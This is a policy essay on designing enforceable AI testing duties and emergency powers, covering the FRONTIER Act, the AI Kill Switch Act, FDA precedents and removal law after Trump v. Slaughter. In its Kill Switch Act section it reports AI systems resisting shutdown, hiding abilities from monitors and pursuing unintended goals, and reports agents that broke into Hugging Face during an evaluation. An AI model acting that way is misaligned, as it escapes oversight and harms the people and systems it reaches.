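Nearly two years passed between the FDA's postponement and the order that corrected it. If a frontier model has a useful life of 10 to 15 months, as Out of Control estimates, a lawsuit that took as long could restart a testing program but would not get a particular model tested before its release. The FDA had also announced in writing what it would not do, which gave the prisoners and the pediatricians an advantage that later plaintiffs may not have. A regulator that let models go untested without saying so might leave no policy to challenge, and the White House has kept even its framework for pre-release access secret.

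### Clear duties, criteria and deadlines

A duty written with the word "shall" is hard to enforce in court unless it requires a specific act. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that a federal agency was letting off-road vehicles damage land that it had to keep suitable for wilderness protection. The Supreme Court accepted that the duty was mandatory, but held that judges can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires, and cannot supervise how well it pursues a broad goal.

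A clause under which a regulator "shall ensure that frontier models are safe" would probably fail for the same reason. A judge could enforce a duty to test each model for specified dangers and send the developer a report, because it is easy to check whether the report exists. Quality is harder to enforce, since an unwilling agency could spend an afternoon on the tests and write two pages. Congress could specify a minimum, such as testing the model without its safeguards and attempting to fine-tune it, but it can't make an unwilling agency do the work diligently.

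Criteria in the act give the judge a standard for reviewing the agency's decision. Executive Order 14409 leaves coverage to the NSA director, who applies classified tests, so a court would have almost no standard to apply even if the order allowed lawsuits. Written criteria also protect developers, who can see in advance whether the law applies to them and can object if officials treat a rival differently. Even with written criteria, reasonable testers may disagree about whether a model gives serious help to an attacker.

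A deadline settles when delay becomes a violation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, a court can order an agency to do what it has unlawfully withheld. Without a deadline, the two sides first have to argue about whether the agency has taken too long. But when an agency misses a deadline, courts usually respond by setting a new one. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, on the licensing of verifiers and on which changes to a model count as substantial. It sets no consequence for missing any of these deadlines.

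### Hammer provisions

A hammer provision imposes a stated consequence automatically if an agency misses its deadline. Congress used several in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, after losing patience with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA had to set standards for treating hazardous wastes before companies buried them, starting with solvents and dioxins by November 8, 1986. The law would have barred companies from burying those wastes at all if the EPA had missed that deadline, but the agency published the standards on November 7.

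A chemical manufacturer would normally be happy for the EPA to take its time, but the threatened ban meant it needed the agency to finish its standards. For some other wastes, Congress chose a weaker consequence, letting companies keep burying them if they met certain conditions. The EPA left many of those wastes without standards until May 1990, when the full ban would have applied to them. So the size of the penalty seems to matter at least as much as the deadline.

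A statutory hammer, a consequence that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline, can also lead to rushed work, as the FDA's deadlines may have done. It puts pressure on the agency only if the consequence falls on someone with influence. If the consequence of not testing a model were that the public went unprotected, developers would not press Congress to make the agency act.

The FRONTIER Act's verification duty works in the opposite way to a hammer provision, because the largest developers escape it for as long as the Under Secretary licenses no verifier. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence requiring each of these developers to give the Commerce Department's own testers the access that the bill promises to verifiers if no verifier has a license a year after enactment. Developers that prefer a private verifier would then have a reason to want the licensing finished. If it never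 was, officials would at least have access to the models.

### Published reasons and reports to Congress

Courts find it easier to review an action than a failure to act, so a statute could require the regulator to publish, for every model and by a fixed date, either a notice that it had tested the model or an explanation of why it had not. Publishing neither would itself violate the statute. Federal law already requires agencies to give brief reasons when they deny a written petition, as Marshall noted in 1985, but that helps only people who know enough to file one.

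Officials can meet a duty to give reasons with stock phrases, and some of the real reasons will be secret. The notice could still include the model's name, the dates of the test, the dangers it covered and the legal basis for any delay without revealing the test questions.

Reports to Congress are weaker because members can ignore them, but they are still worth having if they cover what the regulator failed to do. The U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act would require an annual report, starting by January 1, 2028, on the critical safety incidents that the Under Secretary has reviewed, with details anonymized and combined. But the Under Secretary would not have to list missed deadlines or unprocessed applications for verifier licenses.

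A more revealing report under the bill would come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Each year the office would count the licensed verifiers and assess whether they could meet demand. The office doesn't answer to the president, so an administration that had licensed no verifiers could not keep that fact out of the report. An AI statute could have the same office count the models that developers had released without a government test.

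### Who can sue

A duty is much less useful if nobody can take the agency to court for neglecting it. The hazardous-waste law lets "any person" sue a company for violating the law, or the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty. An AI law could allow both kinds of suit. But Congress cannot waive the requirement that anyone who sues in federal court have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

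The Supreme Court made it harder for advocacy groups to establish standing to sue in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the FDA's decisions to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The justices unanimously held that the challengers had no standing. The doctors didn't prescribe the drug, and the FDA's decisions didn't require them to do anything. The associations said they had spent money on studies and public education, but the Court replied that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing".

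The pediatricians' case depended partly on that kind of argument. Grimm accepted that the health groups lacked information the applications would have produced and were spending time and money to make up for it. After 2024, the spending would probably not be enough. The missing information is a better basis, especially if the statute entitles the public to see it, although a court might still ask what harm the groups suffered from not having it. A safety group that simply wanted more testing would probably lose, but it would have a better chance if the regulator had withheld a test notice that the law required it to publish.

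A developer has an obvious injury when an overdue report holds up its launch, but no reason to complain when its model escapes testing. A rival that went through the tests might have reason to complain if it could show that it lost business because the regulator excused a competitor.

States can also be useful plaintiffs, but there are limits on when they can sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states had no standing to make federal officials arrest more immigrants, even though the statute said officials "shall" take certain people into custody. The justices were reluctant to let anyone use the courts to force arrests or prosecutions. An AI statute would therefore do better to make testing and publication its firmest duties, because they look less like prosecution.

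The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue developers for penalties and court orders. The attorneys general must first opt in to receive federal reports, under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote the regulations, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. Congress could prevent this by letting states opt in with a letter. A state would also have to wait if the US attorney general was already suing over the same violation. States can bring these suits only against developers, so they could not use them to make the Under Secretary license a verifier or read a report.

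### A threshold that moves only upward

Officials can also weaken a law by shrinking the group it applies to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation, but cannot lower them. The bill's required review, held at least every two years, covers only whether an increase is warranted.

Suppose that in 2029 a developer uses better training methods to build a model with 5 × 10^25 operations that is as capable as one that now takes 2 × 10^26. The new model would be just as dangerous, but it would fall below the bill's threshold of 10^26, and the Under Secretary could not bring it under the law. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider such efficiency gains, which are often a reason to lower the threshold.

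Suppose an administration wants less regulation and raises the threshold to 10^27. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer count as a frontier model. Its developer would not have to publish a report on it, and the government could not use the bill's emergency orders against it. A later administration might try to repeal the increase, but developers would argue that Congress had allowed officials only to raise the threshold.

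There are fair reasons for allowing increases. Inflation will push more companies over the financial thresholds, and cheaper computing will let more developers pass 10^26 with models well behind the best. Companies also worry that a regulator will gradually extend its reach to startups. But the bill limits increases by requiring the Under Secretary to take public comments, choose the level that best captures dangerous models and wait at least 180 days before the change takes effect. A court could strike down an increase that ignored those criteria.

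But the bill still gives discretion only to cover fewer models, so it would be easier to weaken than to keep up to date. A better clause would allow the threshold to be raised or lowered under the same criteria. It could also forbid any increase that would exempt a model in which testers had already found a dangerous capability. The bill's cross-references also need fixing, because they point to lettered subsections of the definitions section, such as "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered.

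### Redrafting the June 2026 order

The access clause of Executive Order 14409, under which developers may offer a covered model for up to 30 days, shows how these tools fit together. A legislature could turn it into a lasting duty in five steps:

1. Make access a condition of release. "A developer shall not release a covered model to anyone outside the company until it has given the regulator full access for 30 days." The developer can no longer decline, and the government only has to prove that access was missing. But the regulator could still accept the model and never test it.

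2. Give the regulator a specific task and a date. "The regulator shall test every covered model for serious assistance with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and shall send the developer a written report within 30 days of receiving full access." Officials can't choose which companies to test, and a judge can easily tell whether they have sent the report.

3. Define coverage in the act. "A model is covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or if it performs as well as such a model on the regulator's tests. The regulator may exempt a model only by publishing a finding, based on test results, that it does not provide such assistance." This replaces the NSA director's private decision, and makes it harder for officials to define a model out of the law.

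4. Attach a consequence to silence. "If the report is late, the developer may offer the model to a limited number of customers from its own servers, but shall not release it more widely or publish its weights until the report arrives. The regulator shall publish the reasons for the delay within two days and send them to Congress." The developer now has a strong reason to demand the test, and the public can see that it hasn't happened.

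5. Name the people who can enforce the duty. "A developer awaiting a report, a state attorney general, or a person denied a notice that this section requires may sue the regulator. The court shall rule within 14 days." This prevents officials from quietly holding back a disfavored company's model for months, provided the person suing has standing.

Under this draft, the developer can release the model once the report arrives, whatever the report concludes. Giving officials the power to block the release is a separate choice.

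A president could still undermine the clause by telling prosecutors to ignore violations, as happened with TikTok. But releases that violated the clause would remain illegal, and because the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, a later administration could still seek them. A developer might prefer to have its model tested rather than risk large daily fines.

### When the technology outruns the duty

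The obvious objection is that Congress would be writing today's ideas about AI into a law that could last for decades. The computing threshold is already becoming a poorer guide to capability. A test that Congress required in 2027 might be useless by 2029, and the regulator would still have to run it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support approval rules for AI and think agencies need new authority from Congress to impose them, but they warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for the technology.

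This is a good reason to keep technical details out of the statute, but a much weaker reason to make the whole duty optional. The 1938 drug act did not specify how to run a modern clinical trial, and the FDA's standards have changed greatly under it. An AI statute could similarly require the regulator to test each model, complete a report by a set date and publish it, while letting the regulator choose the tests. These requirements should hold up fairly well as methods change, since a regulator required to test whether models can help with biological weapons could use whatever methods exist in 2035.

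The regulator also needs a quick way to change its methods. Every regulation under the FRONTIER Act has to go through public notice and comment, which often takes a year or more. That is reasonable for deciding which companies the law covers, but too slow for adopting new hacking tests. Congress could let the regulator change its tests by internal order after consulting outside experts, and let it tell developers only which dangers it is testing for.

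The drug import section shows how a law can allow for cases that Congress didn't foresee. The FDA once had to destroy or send back any import with the wrong label, even if the importer could easily have corrected the label. In 1949 Congress added an exception that let the importer post a bond and fix the problem. An AI law could include exceptions from the start, perhaps for an urgent security repair or a model almost identical to one that testers had just examined. Each waiver should name the model, give reasons and expire after a few months unless the regulator renews it. Officials could then respond to surprises but couldn't excuse every developer indefinitely.

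Some legislators might prefer a sunset clause, under which the whole law expires after, say, five years unless Congress renews it. This would guarantee a fresh look at the technology, but it would also let opponents end testing simply by blocking a vote. A required review with a recommendation to Congress would provide much of the same benefit while keeping the duty to test in force as members debated.

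## Limiting the power to block a model

If the law only requires testing, a developer can still release a model that does badly on the tests. Congress could let officials block the release, but they might use that power to punish a company, favor its rival or influence what a chatbot says. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two House bills introduced on July 23, 2026, would create such a power, with very different limits.

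### Why critics distrust the power

A power to block releases is easy to abuse. If a model sells for little more than a year, a six-week delay costs its developer a good part of the revenue, and the official who orders the delay only has to predict a danger. Nobody can later prove that the disaster would not have happened, and some of the evidence will be secret. The official may not even need to issue an order. A company planning a September launch has a reason in August to drop a lawsuit against the government or make its chatbot more favorable to the president, and this would leave no record for a court to review.

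The Cato Institute expects that companies would capture a vetting agency and that politicians would use it against firms they dislike, hurting those firms' employees and investors. It thinks the risk of retaliation is particularly high for AI because people can use models to produce speech.

The critics can cite an example from drug regulation. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, overruled the agency eleven months before a presidential election. In April 2013 a federal judge found that her decision was politically motivated and had no scientific justification. That ruling took sixteen months, even though the FDA had written criteria, a large scientific staff and oversight by the courts.

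These reasons support keeping the power narrow more than they support doing without a statute. Cato itself calls the informal system of June 2026 worse than a formal licensing process, and wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that government must also keep the authority to act when private safety checks fail.

### How section 8 works

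Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release, or internal use of a frontier model only if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, considers it a strength that the department would intervene only in such cases.

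Under the bill, a risk can count as imminent even if the harm is years away. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents that risk today. Congress could fix this by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated period, or before the regulator could finish an ordinary review.

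The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

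If the Commerce Department's June 12 letter to Anthropic had been a provisional order, the bill's deadlines would have fallen as follows:

| Step | Latest date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Congress receives a copy of the order | June 15 |
| The developer applies for a hearing | June 22 |
| The Secretary holds the hearing and decides | July 22 |
| The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it | July 27 |
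| The first final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it | October 25 |

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in the federal rules for suspending contractors it means only enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the department judges its own case. But a late decision helps the developer, because the Secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing is over, and the provisional order lapses after 45 days even if the hearing is still going on.

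Every order must state the conditions that would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the danger passes, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. A provisional order could therefore stay secret unless the developer or a member of Congress revealed it.

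A developer that violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison. The order also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This stops a company from evading an order by copying the model. But developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so a dispute over one model could delay its successor.

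The bill does not require the Secretary to use any of this. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the only mandatory referrals would come from the private verifiers, who would cover roughly five companies. Reports about everyone else's models would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on.

### Forty-five days without a judge

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review an emergency order. It could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The court could not review a provisional order until a final order followed. If the Secretary lifted a provisional order or let it lapse, a court might never decide whether there was enough evidence for it.

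The controls on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days. Under section 8, the government could have imposed the same restriction, negotiated the same concessions and lifted the order before it had to hold a hearing or go to court. This is the bill's most serious weakness as a protection against abuse. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan mentions the hearing and the court but not that an order could end before either was required.

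There is an exception for constitutional claims, but it may be too narrow. It preserves claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer's claim that an order was revenge for its public statements would be different, because it would challenge the order rather than the law. A judge might well hear that claim anyway, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to keep constitutional claims out of court. But the developer would first have to persuade the judge to hear the claim, and its model would be offline in the meantime.

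### Would the bill have stopped the export controls?

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned section 8. Officials could not enforce an action that broke this rule, and the developer could challenge it in court without waiting for a final order.

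The June letter would have met part of this test. It barred foreigners from two models, so it restricted their release, and export law does not mention section 8. But Anthropic would also have had to show that the government acted in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The reported reason, a workaround that opened up the stronger model's hacking abilities, might qualify. The letter gave no details, though, and officials could have replied that they were keeping sensitive technology from foreigners, which is what export controls are for. It would also have been awkward for Anthropic to argue this while telling the public that the flaw was minor.

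So Anthropic would have had a respectable but uncertain case. Even if it had won, the Secretary could have served a provisional order the same afternoon and taken the models offline again, this time with a stated basis, a copy to Congress and a right to a hearing. Those safeguards would have been a real improvement, but the clause would mostly have changed the procedure rather than the result.

The clause also gives officials a reason to cite a danger smaller than a catastrophe, because they can then use any other law that seems to fit instead of following section 8. And it would not have helped OpenAI, which had no order to challenge because it delayed GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

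Congress could widen the clause to cover any restriction based on what a model can do, and require officials who rely on another law to put their reasons in writing. The wider clause would need exceptions for ordinary sanctions, privacy and fraud cases. Congress would also have to specify each agency's role during a live attack. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the FBI, the Pentagon and the federal cybersecurity agency might all be involved, while only the Commerce Department could act against the model.

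### Phenformin

Under section 505(e), the FDA normally has to offer a manufacturer a hearing before withdrawing approval of its drug. An emergency power dating from 1962 lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health" and offer an expedited hearing afterward. The statute forbids the Secretary to delegate this decision, even to the head of the FDA.

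The only well-known use of the power concerned phenformin, a diabetes pill that could make a patient's blood dangerously acidic. About half the patients who developed this condition died. In April 1977 a consumer group petitioned for an emergency suspension, and in May the FDA began the ordinary process of withdrawing the drug. On July 25 Joseph Califano, whose department then oversaw the FDA, declared an imminent hazard. He gave doctors up to 90 days to move patients to other treatments. Some doctors sued, but a federal court in Washington let the suspension stand. The ordinary process finished in November 1978, about a year after the emergency power had ended general sales.

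Califano considered how severe and how likely the harm was, whether the ordinary process would probably end in withdrawal, and whether some other measure would protect patients. He also considered what would happen to people who suddenly lost the drug. Section 8 does not require the Secretary of Commerce to consider the effects of suddenly losing a model, and it should. By the time the government acts, hospitals and power companies may depend on the model, and switching it off suddenly could hurt people.

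The power has probably been used so rarely because manufacturers usually withdraw a drug when the FDA asks. Requiring one named person to make the decision also discourages casual use. Section 8 gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce but does not forbid delegation. The Plan B case shows the drawback of reserving decisions for a cabinet member, who is a politician. A better rule might require both a written technical finding from the regulator's staff and the Secretary's signature, so that neither the staff nor the Secretary could restrict a model alone.

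Phenformin was also an easier case than most AI emergencies would be. Doctors had prescribed it for years and could count the deaths, while officials assessing a new model may have only a recent demonstration.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the November proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence.

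The announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, though, the Secretary can act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The incidents are:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
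- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This is a strange combination. Even if testers found a model very dangerous, the government could not stop it until something went wrong. Yet the last item could cover a fairly trivial failure, since AI agents often misunderstand what people want from them.

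None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said that its agents broke into Hugging Face "during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill was introduced within days of that attack, yet it might not cover it. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but Congress should settle the point in the text. After the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, which he cosponsored, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

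The Kill Switch Act has fewer limits than section 8. Its orders never expire. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The fine for disobeying an order can reach $20 million a day. The bill has no exclusivity clause, so officials could use export law instead.

It is better than section 8 in some ways, though. The company can challenge an order directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, without waiting for a second order. The government's action must be proportionate to the incident, and the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records so that a court could later find out what happened.

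Two proposals from November 2026 are less detailed. The SAFE AI Act outline would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises due process but doesn't describe it. California's recommendations, published on November 18, include powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The governor-elect plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, neither proposal specifies what evidence would justify an order, which leaves officials to decide under pressure.

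That omission matters more than the missing details about courts, because a judge can't easily find that an official misused a standard as vague as "emergency". A state power could also conflict with federal decisions. Section 8's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, and the July text's limits on state law concern disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. California could therefore probably shut down a model that the Commerce Department had cleared. This would be a useful check on a negligent federal government, but it would also give state politicians a way to pressure the same companies. Bureau of AI reports that an updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor for state laws and add penalties for near misses, but mentions no change to the emergency orders.

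### Evidence the developer cannot see

Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA judges models with classified tests, so the best evidence for an emergency order may be secret. Section 8 lets the Secretary black out parts of a published order and send Congress a classified annex, but it has no procedure for classified evidence at the hearing or in court. It also requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". Taken literally, this requirement would force the government either to hand over secrets or to leave out its strongest evidence. Officials would more likely withhold the material, cite national security and leave the dispute to a judge.

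American courts have dealt with similar disputes over secret evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property, but no right to see the classified evidence. When TikTok challenged the law that required its sale, the government offered the Supreme Court classified material that the company's lawyers could not read. The justices decided the case in 2025 without relying on that material. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, warning that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

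A judge could read the secret file in private. This would catch an official who had no evidence, but it wouldn't reliably catch a technical mistake. Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the same flaws that Fable could. A judge who saw only the government's file might never have heard that argument, and few judges could have worked it out themselves.

A safer rule would let people with security clearances see the file on the developer's behalf. Criminal courts already handle secret evidence under a 1980 law that lets the government substitute unclassified summaries for some documents, and defense lawyers with clearances can often read the originals. An AI statute could require the government to give the developer a summary within a few days and the full file to a cleared lawyer and a cleared technical expert. It could also forbid the government to rely on evidence those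 two had not seen. Some secrets would be too sensitive even for them, and the government would then have to either share the secret with them or give up the order. That is a real drawback, but without this rule officials could win cases by classifying the evidence.

### How much proof, and when

Section 8 is fast enough for a real emergency, because the Secretary could serve a provisional order within hours, without a technical assessment or a warning. If a model were helping someone attack hospitals that night, it would be absurd to make the government prove its case first. The problem is that the government could keep acting on a preliminary judgment for another six weeks.

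Ordinary courts handle this problem with temporary restraining orders. A federal judge can grant one without hearing the other side, but it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. Congress could let the Secretary act alone for 14 days and require a judge's approval after that. Under that rule, a judge would have considered the Anthropic restrictions by June 26, four days before the government lifted them. Bullock complained that the government had been caught by surprise that month and that the company had no due process. A 14-day limit would give officials time to respond and give the company a court hearing.

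The amount of proof required should also depend on which mistake is easier to undo. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, a reasonable suspicion should be enough for a short hold, because the release would be permanent and a mistaken hold would delay it by only a few weeks. For a closed model already in use, officials should normally have to try a narrower restriction first, such as blocking one ability or one group of users. Section 8 allows such partial orders but doesn't require the Secretary to prefer them.

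An order under Section 8 binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them violate it, but not an unrelated person who has already downloaded the weights. The power is therefore most useful just before release, when officials may know little about the model unless they have examined it. A regulator that had already tested the model for 30 days could act just as quickly and would have evidence to show the judge.

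## Who holds the power: removal, funding and staff

Even if a statute requires officials to test every frontier model, someone still appoints those officials, pays them and can fire them. The FDA has a strong scientific reputation but hardly any legal independence, although people who want an "FDA for AI" often picture an agency beyond the reach of politicians.

### The FDA's place in the government

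The FDA belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services. The president chooses its commissioner with the Senate's consent and can fire the commissioner at any time, for any reason. The drug act gives its main powers to the health secretary, who delegates most of them to the commissioner and can take a decision back. The secretary can also veto the agency's rules, according to The Counter's *Could food safety be improved if FDA had more independence?*

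In practice, secretaries have mostly left drug decisions to the scientists. The best-known exception is the dispute over Plan B, which began eight years before Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the agency. In December 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to let women buy Plan B without a prescription. Senior officials rejected the application the next year, then postponed a decision on a revised one, and the head of the agency's women's health office resigned in protest. In 2006 the FDA allowed sales without a prescription to women aged 18 and over. In 2009 Edward Korman, a federal judge in Brooklyn, ruled that political pressure had distorted the process. He lowered the age to 17 and told the agency to reconsider the remaining restrictions.

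BioSpace's *Seven Former FDA Commissioners Offer Reasons for Agency Independence* reports that Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, backed by the FDA's scientists, decided in 2011 to lift the age limit on the one-pill version. Sebelius said she overrode the decision because the manufacturer's studies did not cover the youngest girls who can become pregnant, some of whom are about 11. Her reason wasn't absurd, but the FDA did not usually demand separate data on such a small age group. In his 2013 ruling, Korman criticized this departure from the agency's practice and gave the FDA 30 days to drop the age limit. The government appealed, then gave up in June. That month the FDA approved unrestricted sales of the one-pill version, more than nine years after its advisers' vote.

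Sebelius had the legal power to overrule Hamburg, the commissioner, but the scientific conclusion that Hamburg and her staff had already put on record helped the challengers a great deal. This is another reason to require an AI regulator's staff to put their technical finding in writing. An official who disagrees with it should have to explain why.

In January 2019 seven former commissioners from both parties proposed taking the FDA out of the Department of Health and Human Services, arguing that an independent agency would regulate more consistently on the basis of science (Califf, Hamburg and colleagues, *Seven Former FDA Commissioners*, 2019). Another group of former officials replied that the department and the White House budget office did meddle too much, but opposed a separate agency (*FDA reform*, Health Affairs Blog, 2019).

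After the move, no secretary could have overruled the commissioner, but the president could still have fired the commissioner. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, is outside every department, and presidents replace its head whenever they like. Protecting an agency's leaders from being fired this way requires a separate clause in the law, and the Supreme Court has now largely ruled out such clauses.

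### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Slaughter*

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, over policy differences. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died the next year, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In a 1926 case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court had ruled that presidents may remove executive officers. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) it unanimously sided with the estate, reasoning that the FTC's work was closer to that of a legislature and a court. Congress relied on this reasoning to protect the members of dozens of other commissions from removal.

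President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He alleged no misconduct in his letters to them, saying only that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld Slaughter's removal in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The FTC does this when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court.

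An AI regulator with an approval rule and a right to seek fines would do much the same things, so Congress almost certainly can't protect its leaders from removal by the president. If Congress tried, a court would probably strike down the protection and leave the rest of the agency standing, as the Supreme Court has done in earlier cases.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court voted five to four against letting the president remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continued. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) stresses that this was an interim ruling, and that the president could try again after giving her notice and a chance to respond. The majority relied on a tradition of central banking dating to the 1790s. Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Amy Coney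 Barrett, dissenting, found the two decisions in "serious tension". An AI regulator has no such history, so it is very unlikely to benefit from the exception.

### What Congress can still use

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or more than a simple majority for a decision, and it can set procedures that an agency must follow. The mandatory duties and deadlines discussed earlier are procedures of this kind, and they bind officials whether or not the president can fire them.

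Voting rules are riskier because the president could leave a commission with too few members to act. Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission, limits the president's party to three seats, and requires four votes for every decision. The commission could block a model only if at least one member of the other party agreed. But if the president fired both minority members, as happened at the FTC, the remaining three could not decide anything. No new model could be released if the law required approval first, and testing would stop if the law allowed release by default. A four-vote rule makes sense for blocking a model or exempting one from testing, but routine tests shouldn't need a vote.

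The ruling also leaves room for a body that investigates but doesn't enforce. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may count as such assistance. Congress could therefore give some testing to a body like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term. That body would report its findings, and an executive branch official would decide what to do about them.

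This division would make it much harder for an administration to suppress a bad result, but the testers would depend on others for access to models. If the testers could fine a developer that refused access, they would probably be enforcing the law against a private party, and the president would have to control them. So the executive branch would have to enforce the duty to give access, and it might choose not to.

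*Slaughter* interprets the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so it doesn't stop a state from protecting its own AI regulator from its governor.

### Protecting the people who run the tests

People well below the head of an AI regulator would do most of its work. The Constitution distinguishes among principal officers, who answer directly to the president; "inferior officers", who have significant authority but work under someone else; and ordinary employees. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), a case about a naval cadet engineer, the Supreme Court held that Congress may limit the removal of inferior officers whom a department head appoints.

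That rule has survived so far. The administration fired Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, in February 2025, and argued that *Slaughter* made such officials removable at will. Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected the argument in July 2026. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, think the judge was right, because the president can fire a superior who can override an inferior officer's decisions. In October another judge ordered the Justice Department to reinstate Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor, with back pay (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). In early December a court let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

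Job protections are worth less if no impartial body will hear an employee's complaint. Federal employees must normally take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board first. The president can now fire the board's members at will, and its two remaining members have held that they lack jurisdiction when an agency can describe the person it fired as an inferior officer. An appeals court was due to hear a challenge to that position by late December 2026, according to Ricketts (2026) in *Quick Take*. The Supreme Court will probably make the final decision, and the broad language of *Slaughter* gives the administration some support.

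Congress could reduce the risk by separating the job of testing models from the job of deciding what happens to them. Whether an official counts as an employee depends on whether the law gives them significant decisions to make, so Baker and colleagues found Comans a close case even though she supervised about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion. Testers who only examine models and write reports would very likely be employees, who have the strongest claim to protection. The statute could also make it illegal to punish a tester for an honest finding, and let the tester go straight to a federal court.

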